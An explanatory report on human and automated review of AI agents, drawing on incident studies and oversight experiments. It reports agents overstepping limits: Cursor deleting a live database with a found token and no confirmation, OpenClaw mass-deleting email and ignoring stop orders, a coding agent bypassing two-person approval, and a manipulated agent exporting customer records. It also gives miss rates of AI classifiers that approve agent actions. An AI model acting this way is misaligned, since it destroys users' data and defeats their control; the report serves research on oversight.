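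Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents involving AI agents. They drew on the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which summarise publicly reported cases of AI systems causing harm or controversy and link to news reports about them. The two collections held 3,754 records in June 2026. The researchers looked for incidents that involved any of 98 agent products, carried an "agentic" tag, or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They then read the linked reports and excluded 255, for example because the system wasn't an agent or had done no actual harm.

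The search missed some relevant incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the records it had passed over and found that 23 (8%) belonged in the study. At that rate, the two collections held roughly 230 more.

Wang and colleagues also split the incidents by autonomy. In the 453 low-autonomy cases, a person took part in the work and was involved whenever the system contributed something. In the 242 high-autonomy cases, the agent took the lead, and the person only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed the results. Someone who answers permission prompts would therefore count as working with a high-autonomy agent. Many of the low-autonomy systems were chatbots and voice assistants, which most people would not call agents.

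### Five types of failure

The researchers sorted the failures into 12 types. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed well, with a κ of 0.74 to 0.93 depending on the type. Five types are most relevant to human review. The percentages are shares of all incidents at the same level of autonomy.

| Type of failure | Total | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
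| Undetected failure: nobody notices the error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Failed stop or handoff: someone tries to regain control and does not succeed | 42 | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| No effective repair: the people affected cannot undo or correct the harm | 42 | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
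| Limited visibility: users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |

Of these five, the most common is undetected failure at low autonomy and lack of time to intervene at high autonomy. This difference makes sense, because a chatbot's mistake seldom involves an action that anyone could interrupt.

Wang and colleagues warn, however, that the counts cover publicly documented cases and do not estimate how often each type occurs in use. They draw no conclusions from differences in the counts. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones come from the later years, so the contrast may partly reflect newer products or changes in what journalists covered.

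### From types to stages

One incident can belong to several types, so the rows can't be added up to give totals for failures of perception (undetected failure and limited visibility) and failures of intervention (the other three). The researchers assigned 1,142 codes to the 695 incidents, or about 1.6 each.

None of the 12 types is specifically for people who saw the evidence and misjudged it, because Wang and colleagues based the types on what the source reports could show and avoided inferring anyone's mental state. Such misjudgments must therefore be counted under the other types, probably mostly as undetected failures. For example, the consultancy Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. The failure would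 count as undetected whether someone at Deloitte read the quotation and found it plausible or nobody checked it.

Lack of time to intervene is also a mixed category. In one case, an attacker used a routine-sounding request to get a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. The agent didn't need approval, and the log recorded the export only after the data had left. Wang and colleagues classify this as a lack of timely intervention. But if the staff had no evidence of the export until it was too late, the earliest failure was one of perception. If many of the 54 high-autonomy cases are like this one, slow or missing evidence is a bigger problem than the table suggests.

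Other failures of review fall outside these five types. A Tesla driver who died in a crash had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was running, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. Wang and colleagues classify that case as unhealthy dependency. In an outage at Amazon's cloud service, a coding agent inherited an engineer's access and bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. They classify that case as an overextension of authority.

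Neither repository records how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether it had to stop for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result. Assigning an incident to a stage usually requires asking the people involved.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the agent was working on a task in a staging environment, a test copy of a system. It ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

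The agent had found an access token on a developer's machine. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also allowed deletions. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a single request to the cloud provider, Railway, deleted the database and all its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

Crane said that the agent did not ask for confirmation (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*), so there was no proposal to review, unlike in the ticket seller's case. It is less clear whether anyone was watching. *AI agents behaving badly*, by the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes Crane as monitoring the agent at the time and unable to do anything. The review failed at intervention if he saw the deletion starting and understood it, or at perception if he learned of it only when it was over. The incident database's summary mentions the agent, the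 token and the provider, but not what Crane saw.

He would have had very little time in any case. Nine seconds is about as long as participants in Yan's experiment took to answer one plainly worded permission prompt, and they did not have to notice for themselves that something was happening. Stopping the agent would have helped only before it sent the request. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that deletions requested by software took effect immediately and could not be undone, while customers had 48 hours to undo deletions they made through the website's dashboard. After the incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour period for both.

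Car-rental businesses lost access to customer records and bookings for more than 30 hours. Crane first wrote that three months of reservations were gone, but he had the data back by the following Monday. Anyone who classified the case from the first reports would have recorded it as a permanent data loss.

### An inbox that its owner could not protect

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, gave a fuller account of what she saw. In February 2026, she was using OpenClaw, an AI assistant, on her email when it began deleting messages in bulk, although she had told it to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue ordered it to stop by instant message, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, so she ran to the computer it was running on. In a message quoted by IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing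 a Bomb'*, she told the assistant that it had stopped only when she killed every process on the machine. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang and colleagues.

Yue had two opportunities to prevent the deletions. The first was to be the confirmation request she had asked for, but it never appeared, so she had no evidence to judge. The second came while the assistant was running, when she noticed and understood the problem but could not stop the assistant until she reached the computer. Calling this a "failed stop" leaves out that she eventually succeeded and saved whatever was left in the inbox.

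Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports a possible reason the assistant did not ask Yue first. Yue thought her inbox might have been too large for the assistant, which compresses earlier material when it runs out of room. Her instruction to ask first may have been lost in the process. Wang and colleagues say more generally that an agent weighs a prohibition in a prompt against its other instructions, so it can still do what the prompt prohibits. The same applies to an order to stop, so Yue's phone gave her what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

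### An access check that worked backwards

Wang and colleagues give Lovable, a service that uses AI to build websites and apps for people without technical training, as an example of undetected failure at high autonomy. They write that its agent produced a login check that blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones, and that more than 170 apps shipped with this flaw. News reports show that this account combines two separate findings.

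In February 2026, Taimur Khan found the backwards check in one app, a teaching tool that Lovable had featured on its own site. The flaw exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. It also let strangers delete accounts and send bulk emails without logging in, according to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*.

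The figure of 170 comes from a March 2025 scan of 1,645 Lovable apps, described in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025). Two employees of Replit, a competitor, found that 170 of the apps let anyone read information about their users. Those apps' databases had the wrong access settings, which is a different mistake from a backwards login check. Khan cited the scan when he wrote about his own discovery, which may be how the two became mixed up.

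The backwards check should have been fairly easy to find by trying the app with and without logging in. It should also have locked out legitimate users, so it is surprising that it lasted until an outsider found it. Most likely, nobody tried the app both ways, which would be a failure to notice the error. But a developer may have read the faulty line and thought it was right.

Wrong database settings were harder to notice. After complaints in spring 2025, Lovable added a security scan for apps about to go live. According to the Replit report, the scan checked only whether access controls were switched on, not whether they were correct. An app could pass the scan and still expose everyone's data, a silent defect like those in the programming experiment. Customers with no technical training would probably not have known what else to test, and many would not have understood the settings even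 if they had opened them.

Lovable itself had a chance to intervene. Matt Palmer, one of the two Replit employees, told the company about a leak in one app and says it replied that there was no issue. Lovable had the evidence by then, so its failure came after noticing. It may have misjudged the problem, or understood it and considered it the customer's job to fix. The official vulnerability entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), supports the second possibility. It notes that the supplier disputes the flaw because each customer is responsible for protecting their app's data.

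### Which failures become incidents?

Repositories contain only failures that somebody eventually noticed, including those the table lists as "undetected". Many others probably remain hidden. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the security firm Crissy Field examined 34,545 Lovable projects that used a common database service. The firm found 24,664 sites that sent database entries to visitors who had not logged in, including 7,403 that sent email addresses. Some of the data may have been meant for the public, but a repository could easily record thousands of exposed apps as a single incident.

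Successful reviews are also missing from the records, since there is usually no harm to report when a reviewer refuses a deletion in time. We can't use the 42 failed stops to calculate how often interventions succeed, because we don't know how many attempts to stop an agent worked.

Sudden, obvious harm is much more likely to become public, because a founder whose database disappears finds out quickly and has a reason to write about it. Suppose reviewers fail to stop 1,000 harmful actions, 800 because they don't notice the harm (perception failures) and 200 because they recognize it but don't stop it in time (intervention failures). If 2% of the perception failures and 20% of the intervention failures become public, a repository will contain 16 perception failures and 40 intervention failures. Intervention would appear to be the bigger problem, even though perception failures were four times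 as common.

This is one reason the records can point to a different stage from the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which 34 of the 43 misses were failures of perception on the stricter count. The researchers had planted the defects, so they could count the ones participants never noticed.

The tasks also differed, since participants in the experiment could correct any defect they recognised, while Yue could not stop her assistant in time. People may mainly fail to notice problems when the work can wait for them, and more often fail to stop them when the agent acts immediately. The public records are not enough to tell how much of the difference comes from the agents' speed and how much from which incidents get reported. An organisation could find out for its own agents by logging every review, including those in which the reviewer rejected the action in time.

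## What helps reviewers notice a problem?

Adding the target database's address to a permission prompt gives the engineer evidence she didn't have. Sending her fewer prompts is meant to give her time to read each one and notice the evidence it already contains. Adding the address won't help if she has stopped reading prompts, and having more time to read them won't help if they omit the address.

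### Fewer requests

Claude Code's auto mode removes most permission prompts by having a second AI model, the classifier, decide whether the agent may go ahead. According to Anthropic, actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, proceed without this check, as do commands the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule. Edits to files inside the project also skip it, because the user can review them later through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one approving every Python command, because they would let almost anything skip the check.

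The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, which could persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous, and the contents of files and web pages, which could contain an attacker's instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

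Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Sound actions blocked (10,000 staff actions) | Real overreaching actions missed (52) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A person who did the same would have failed at interpretation. The classifier may also lack evidence. In the ticket seller's case, the address was in a file the agent had read, so the classifier would receive it only if the agent repeated it in a command.

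Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent could touch or how much damage it might do. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions. More than a third of all actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were edits inside the project. Among the actions it evaluated, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates describe unusually hard cases. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

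The classifier is far better than people at catching plainly dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that in the experiment where 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused a planted command, the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers had refused only six of the commands it let through, so adding their review would have caught just six more. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

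OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 720 would previously have needed the user's approval. An AI reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and only three requests reached the user. With so few requests left, how carefully people read them has little effect on the catch rate, which depends almost entirely on the AI reviewer. The AI reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial examples of overreach.

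### How good does a filter have to be?

A filter could also send suspicious requests to a person and let the rest proceed. Suppose 5 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and the filter sends the person 50 requests, including 4 of the 5 harmful ones.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed | 1,000 | 50 |
| Harmful requests among them | 5 (0.5%) | 4 (8%) |
| Share of these that the reviewer catches | 40% | 70% |
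| Harmful requests caught | 2 | 2.8 |

The filter hides one harmful request from the reviewer, so she has to catch two of the other four, or 50%, to do as well as before. In general, if a filter passes on a share s of the harmful requests and she used to catch a share d, she has to catch d/s of those that reach her. A reviewer who already catches more than 80% will do worse with this filter, even if she catches every harmful request that reaches her.

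There is reason to expect the reviewer to do better, since she has more time for each request and people tend to miss fewer targets when targets are more common. She would also interrupt the agent less often. If she wrongly refuses 5% of sound requests, false alarms fall from about 50 to about 2.

In the best available test, an experiment by Yan, there was no sign that filtering out some prompts helped reviewers block more actions that went beyond the task. One group had to approve all 18 actions in a simulated day. For another group of 44 people, a model let eight of those actions proceed and asked about the other ten, which included all seven overreaching actions. The second group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, yet blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% in the first group. The difference may be due to chance. Eighteen prompts may be too few to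 tire anyone, in which case the filter had little fatigue to relieve. Participants may also have read the prompts all along and not objected to what they read.

In practice, filters may let through more than 20% of harmful requests. Meta has a model that scores how likely a code change is to cause an incident. By flagging 10% of changes, it can catch 60% of those that cause incidents, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). If reviewers catch 40% of harmful changes when they review everything, they would have to catch about 67% of the harmful changes flagged by the model to catch as many overall.

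Meta merges low-risk changes without human review after other checks, including one by an AI reviewer. The changes its system reviewed were a third as likely as other changes to be reverted and a fiftieth as likely to cause an incident. These rates are reassuring about the changes the system lets through, but changes selected for low risk would be expected to have low rates. The comparison doesn't measure whether people now catch more problems in the changes they still review.

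### Predicting what the user would say

A filter can also be designed to predict the user's answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding whether it could share particular data with a particular tool, such as passport details with a travel-booking service. They could answer yes or no, either permanently or for that occasion only.

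The researchers gave a language model each person's age, education, attitudes to privacy and earlier answers. They also used collaborative filtering, a method common in film recommendations, to guess each person's choices from those of people who had answered similarly. They added the confident guesses to the model's input. The model then predicted whether the person would allow or refuse new requests.

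The system Wu and colleagues tested correctly predicted whether users would allow or refuse a request 85.1% of the time, but it would have allowed 15.2% of the requests that users refused. When the researchers kept only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of requests, so users would still have to answer almost three quarters themselves. For users with no earlier answers, accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than approving every request, because about 69% of the answers were approvals.

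These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because the researchers tested it only on permanent answers and left out cases where people wanted to decide again next time, which are likely to be harder to predict. A more basic problem is that the model learns people's mistakes along with their preferences. When the assistant asked for data it didn't need and participants wrongly believed it was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A model that predicted people's answers perfectly would approve those requests too, without anyone reviewing them.

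### Severity tiers

Another approach is to keep all the warnings but interrupt people only for the serious ones. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same database of drug interactions. One centre sorted its alerts into three tiers. Doctors could not override alerts about the most dangerous combinations, moderately serious alerts interrupted them but allowed an override, and the mildest appeared without interrupting. At the other centre, every alert interrupted the doctor and allowed an override.

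Doctors at the centre with tiers accepted all of the most severe alerts because they could not override them, while doctors at the other centre accepted 34%. The moderately serious alerts are better evidence because doctors at both centres could override them. Doctors accepted 29% of these with tiers and 10% without. This fits the idea that people pay more attention when trivial alerts stop interrupting them, but the researchers did not assign doctors to the centres at random, and accepting an alert isn't always the right decision.

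Coding agents already have stricter approval rules for some actions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode of Claude Code automatically approves a recognised attempt to delete critical folders, although users can turn off this protection in the mode that skips all other checks.

Tiers are hard to assign well. The ticket seller's delete command is routine on the test copy and disastrous on the live database, so a tier based on the word DELETE would be wrong for one of them. AI can help with the sorting, but it makes mistakes too. Yan had a language model sort 120 tools by what they do, such as deleting things or spending money, using only the tools' descriptions. With the model's labels, a ban on one of these categories would have missed 14% of the tools in it and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. A dangerous action placed in the lowest tier may get less attention than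 it would without tiers.

### Warnings that change their appearance

If habituation is the problem, changing how a warning looks may help. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tested this with brain imaging and eye tracking over five working days. Participants' attention to repeated warnings declined during each day and partly recovered overnight. It declined much less when the warnings kept changing their appearance. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones heeded permission warnings less and less over time, but the decline was smaller for those who saw varied designs.

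This is good evidence that variation slows habituation, although three weeks is short compared with the months a developer may spend with one agent. A developer may also see more warnings in a day than the participants saw in a week. Variation can also make information harder to find, because people rely on a familiar layout to find it quickly. If the target database appears in a different place each time, the engineer may take longer to find it, or fail to. It would be safer to vary colours and borders and keep the important facts in a fixed place.

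Making people interact with the decisive detail seems to help for longer than only delaying them. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) showed people the same pop-up repeatedly and then changed the text in one field. Without any aid, the share who responded to the change fell to about a third as people got used to the pop-up. Designs that only delayed people helped, but lost some of their effect with repetition. Two designs that forced people to interact with the field showed no significant loss.

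For the delete command, the equivalent would be a prompt that makes the engineer type the target database's name. She would then almost certainly notice `orders-main`, though she might still mistake it for the test server. Typing a name before every routine command would be maddening, so this only makes sense for the most severe tier.

### Showing what a command would do

None of these designs help if the screen doesn't show what makes an action dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, a command that normally deletes files the computer can regenerate. What it deletes depends on instructions in a separate file, so the same command can erase a project's source code and its history.

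The Caper system tries out a command before an AI approver decides whether to allow it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there without network access and records the effects. It then condenses the record to a few kilobytes, listing changed files, any passwords or keys the command read, and attempted connections. The approver compares these effects with the user's request. If it approves the command, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was rejected.

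The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks, compared with at least 35.3% under each of six existing systems. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of these. Approvers that read only the text tended to treat the two versions alike because the text was identical.

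The approver was always an AI model, so the result shows the value of the evidence but not whether people would notice it. For people, the closest test is by Hossain and colleagues, in which fuller prompts led to fewer unsafe approvals but slower answers.

Trying commands out also has limits. Restoring a snapshot can't undo anything outside the workspace, so Caper cuts off the network. A trial run of the ticket seller's command should reveal an attempted connection to a database, but not that the command would delete 212,000 rows. To find that out, the company would have to count the rows with a query first, or try the command on a recent copy of the database.

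### Highlighting the decisive detail

Reviewers can miss evidence of a problem when it appears in a trace among forty settings. Highlighting the relevant line should help if the software can identify it. If the software could always do so with certainty, it could simply block the action. In practice, it will highlight some harmless lines and miss some dangerous ones.

In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) studied how well people find targets that software fails to mark. Volunteers searched noisy images for a target while a camera tracked their eyes. For some volunteers, software marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distracting items. In the first experiment, the marks made people better at detecting targets overall. But people missed unmarked targets more often than similar targets in searches without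 marks, and they examined less of the image. In the second experiment, the marks gave information about what an item was, and they neither helped nor significantly hurt performance.

Whether software that highlights errors helps reviewers overall depends on how many of the errors it marks. Imagine that reviewers catch 50% of errors without highlights. With highlights, they catch 80% of the marked errors but only 30% of the unmarked ones. If the software marks 75% of errors, reviewers catch 67.5% overall. If it marks only 30%, they catch 45%, fewer than without highlights. At these invented rates, the software has to mark more than 40% of errors to help.

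A highlighter that marks dangerous verbs would be a poor choice for the ticket seller because it would draw the engineer's eye to DELETE and away from the address. Reading the trace before turning on the highlights would probably keep her from overlooking the unmarked lines, but it would take longer.

### Shorter queues and shifts

Organisations can also limit how many items a person reviews and for how long. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about more selective approaches, such as concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops did not measure how many grading errors each approach caught.

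The largest test of fatigue suggests that it matters less than one might think. In England's breast-screening programme, two people read each mammogram, usually working through a batch in the same order. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial of about 1.2 million women in which the second reader went through some batches in reverse, so that the two readers would not both be tired when they read the same women's mammograms. Reversing the order did not increase the number of cancers found.

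Those readers were specialists working through batches of limited length, and they knew that a miss could be fatal. Anthropic's paid testers, by contrast, refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Even if a limit on prompts kept everyone at the early refusal rate of about 17%, they would still approve about 83% of the dangerous commands. Once a reviewer reached the limit, someone else would have to take over or the agent would have to wait. In code review, files at the end of a list get less attention. Changing the order for each reviewer would be easier, but the mammography trial is a reason not to expect much from it.

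### Planting false threats

Airports plant false threats to keep screeners alert. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial if she marked the bag as suspicious, or that she missed it if she let the bag pass. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and the feedback shows them mistakes they would otherwise never learn about.

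A series of laboratory experiments gives the idea some support. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. The method that worked was regularly interrupting the search with short periods in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. People then missed fewer targets when targets were rare again and they got no feedback. The researchers found that rarity had changed people's threshold for reporting a target, not their ability to recognise one. Lowering the threshold again causes more false alarms.

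So the gain can carry over to unplanted targets, at least for a while and when they resemble the practice targets. It is less clear whether it carries over to real bombs. Screeners may learn to recognise the inserted pictures themselves, for instance by their edges. They may also get better only at finding the kinds of weapon in the picture library. In the airport-screening game described earlier, players still missed most of the rarest items, so frequent practice with some threats doesn't guarantee success with others. Real bombs are too rare to settle the question, so an airport would have to send undercover testers with realistic weapons through checkpoints that use the false images and checkpoints that don't.

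Anthropic's experiment showed that adding fake requests to an agent's permission requests is technically possible. But if the evidence is meant to be in the trace, the software also has to invent earlier steps that fit. In the ticket seller's case, it would have to add a false configuration file and return a believable row count if the engineer asked for one. It should reveal the test as soon as she answers, so that she doesn't start repairing a problem that doesn't exist. It also has to hide her answer from the agent, which might otherwise change its plan because she refused something it never proposed.

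Answering seeded prompts would take little time. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, so she meets a real case about every ten working days. Two seeded prompts a day would make dangerous requests about twenty times as common and take her only a minute or so to answer. False alarms could be a bigger burden. If she becomes more suspicious and refuses 6% of sound requests instead of 3%, she will interrupt the agent three more times a day.

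A company could test whether seeding works by randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without it for several weeks. It would then test every reviewer with a harmful action of a kind it had never seeded, prepared by people who had not designed the seeds. If seeding raised the catch rate from 14% to 28%, about 130 reviewers in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. The company would also have to compare the groups' false-alarm rates.

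## What helps reviewers judge what they see?

An engineer who sees `orders-main` in a permission prompt still has to work out that it is the live database. Designers have tried explaining the agent's work better, having reviewers form their own view first, and adding a second reviewer. Researchers have tested better explanations directly on people who check AI agents, and so far the explanations have raised reviewers' confidence more than their accuracy.

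### Checking the work of a web-browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent carries out tasks in a web browser. Its trace contains the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots.

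In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and guessed it. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay different prices.

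Noticing something odd often wasn't enough. Three participants had doubts about how the agent was working but decided not to check. One of them saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." In a simpler task, ordering a pizza, the only wrong result came from a participant who believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when the browser showed two.

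Some of the questions also had no single right answer. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted to handle it differently. A reviewer in that position has to decide what she wants before she can judge whether the agent did it.

### Why a sensible process can mislead

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter designs. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main steps. The second was a text with citations linking each statement to a screenshot. The third was a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct.

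| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers represent 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each design had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the errors may have been easier to find in the tasks used with the list of requirements. People also spent longer with that design and went back to the full trace more often.

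Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable or resembled what they would have done. In the aquarium example, a reasonable process is to look up the prices, multiply by four and compare the total with the cost of the passes. An agent can follow all of those steps and still get the wrong answer because it guessed one price, and a flowchart of the steps doesn't show that the price was a guess.

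Knowing the process helped when the agent had left out a step. One participant caught an error because the agent had never checked, as the task required, whether a review's author had a child. So an outline of the steps can help reviewers spot a bad plan, but it is weak evidence that the agent carried out its plan properly.

Supporting evidence can mislead in the same way. Some participants accepted wrong answers because the interface showed a screenshot for every claim, although they hadn't looked at them all. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI system more, whether or not it was right.

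### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best parts of these designs. The new interface listed requirements and assumptions below the full trace and linked each to the relevant text and screenshots. A requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if something contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

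The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the new and the old interface, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. J is a correction slightly below 1, used because small samples tend to exaggerate such gaps. For example, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second gap is about 0.67 standard deviations, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The effect is written as −0.65 because the time fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

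| Outcome | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With so few people, all three intervals are wide, and the one for time includes zero. The paper's averages imply that the new interface didn't help participants catch more errors, since they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly because they wrongly rejected two right answers with the old trace and none with the new interface. The redesign also left them more confident about the 11 wrong answers they missed.

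The researchers acknowledge that the green ticks may be part of the reason. They placed the ticks by hand, following the agent's own account, so the interface showed a tick even when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. One participant complained that a tick looked "100% confident". People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

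For the ticket seller, a tick beside the requirement "deletes only test records" would be worse than no tick, because it would present the agent's mistake as a confirmed fact. The list of assumptions is more promising. The engineer might misread the name `orders-main`, but she could check the statement "Assumes that `orders-main` is the test database". Participants praised the assumptions and used some of them to find errors, but the study didn't test them separately from the ticks.

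### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If a plausible answer makes people less critical, it might help to have them answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give an answer they could later revise, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. Psychologists call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think.

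When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it immediately identified the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time. The forcing designs raised this to 27%, still far below the 49% for people with no AI. Answering first was not significantly better than waiting or clicking.

People answered about the same share of all questions correctly with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). These averages imply that forcing made them somewhat less likely to be right when the AI was right (about 67% compared with 72%). Catching more of the AI's mistakes is worth that loss for actions like deleting customer orders. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so people who can turn such a feature off probably will.

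People who have formed their own view may still give it up. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates from tissue images both on their own and with AI advice. Their final estimates gave the advice nearly as much weight as their own assessment, whether it made them more accurate or less, and time pressure increased its influence. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), all 400 participants answered difficult logic questions before seeing a language model's advice, half of which was wrong. They got 36% right alone and 46% with the advice. They would have got 62% right if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the model had it. Some groups also saw warnings or highlighting on uncertain words, but these mostly made people rely less on both good and bad advice.

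When the answer is a piece of writing, people can combine their own answer with the AI's instead of choosing between them. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had 34 people use a reference document to write answers to employees' questions. Some who had to write their own answer before seeing the AI's added the AI's text to theirs, even when their own answer was correct and the two conflicted.

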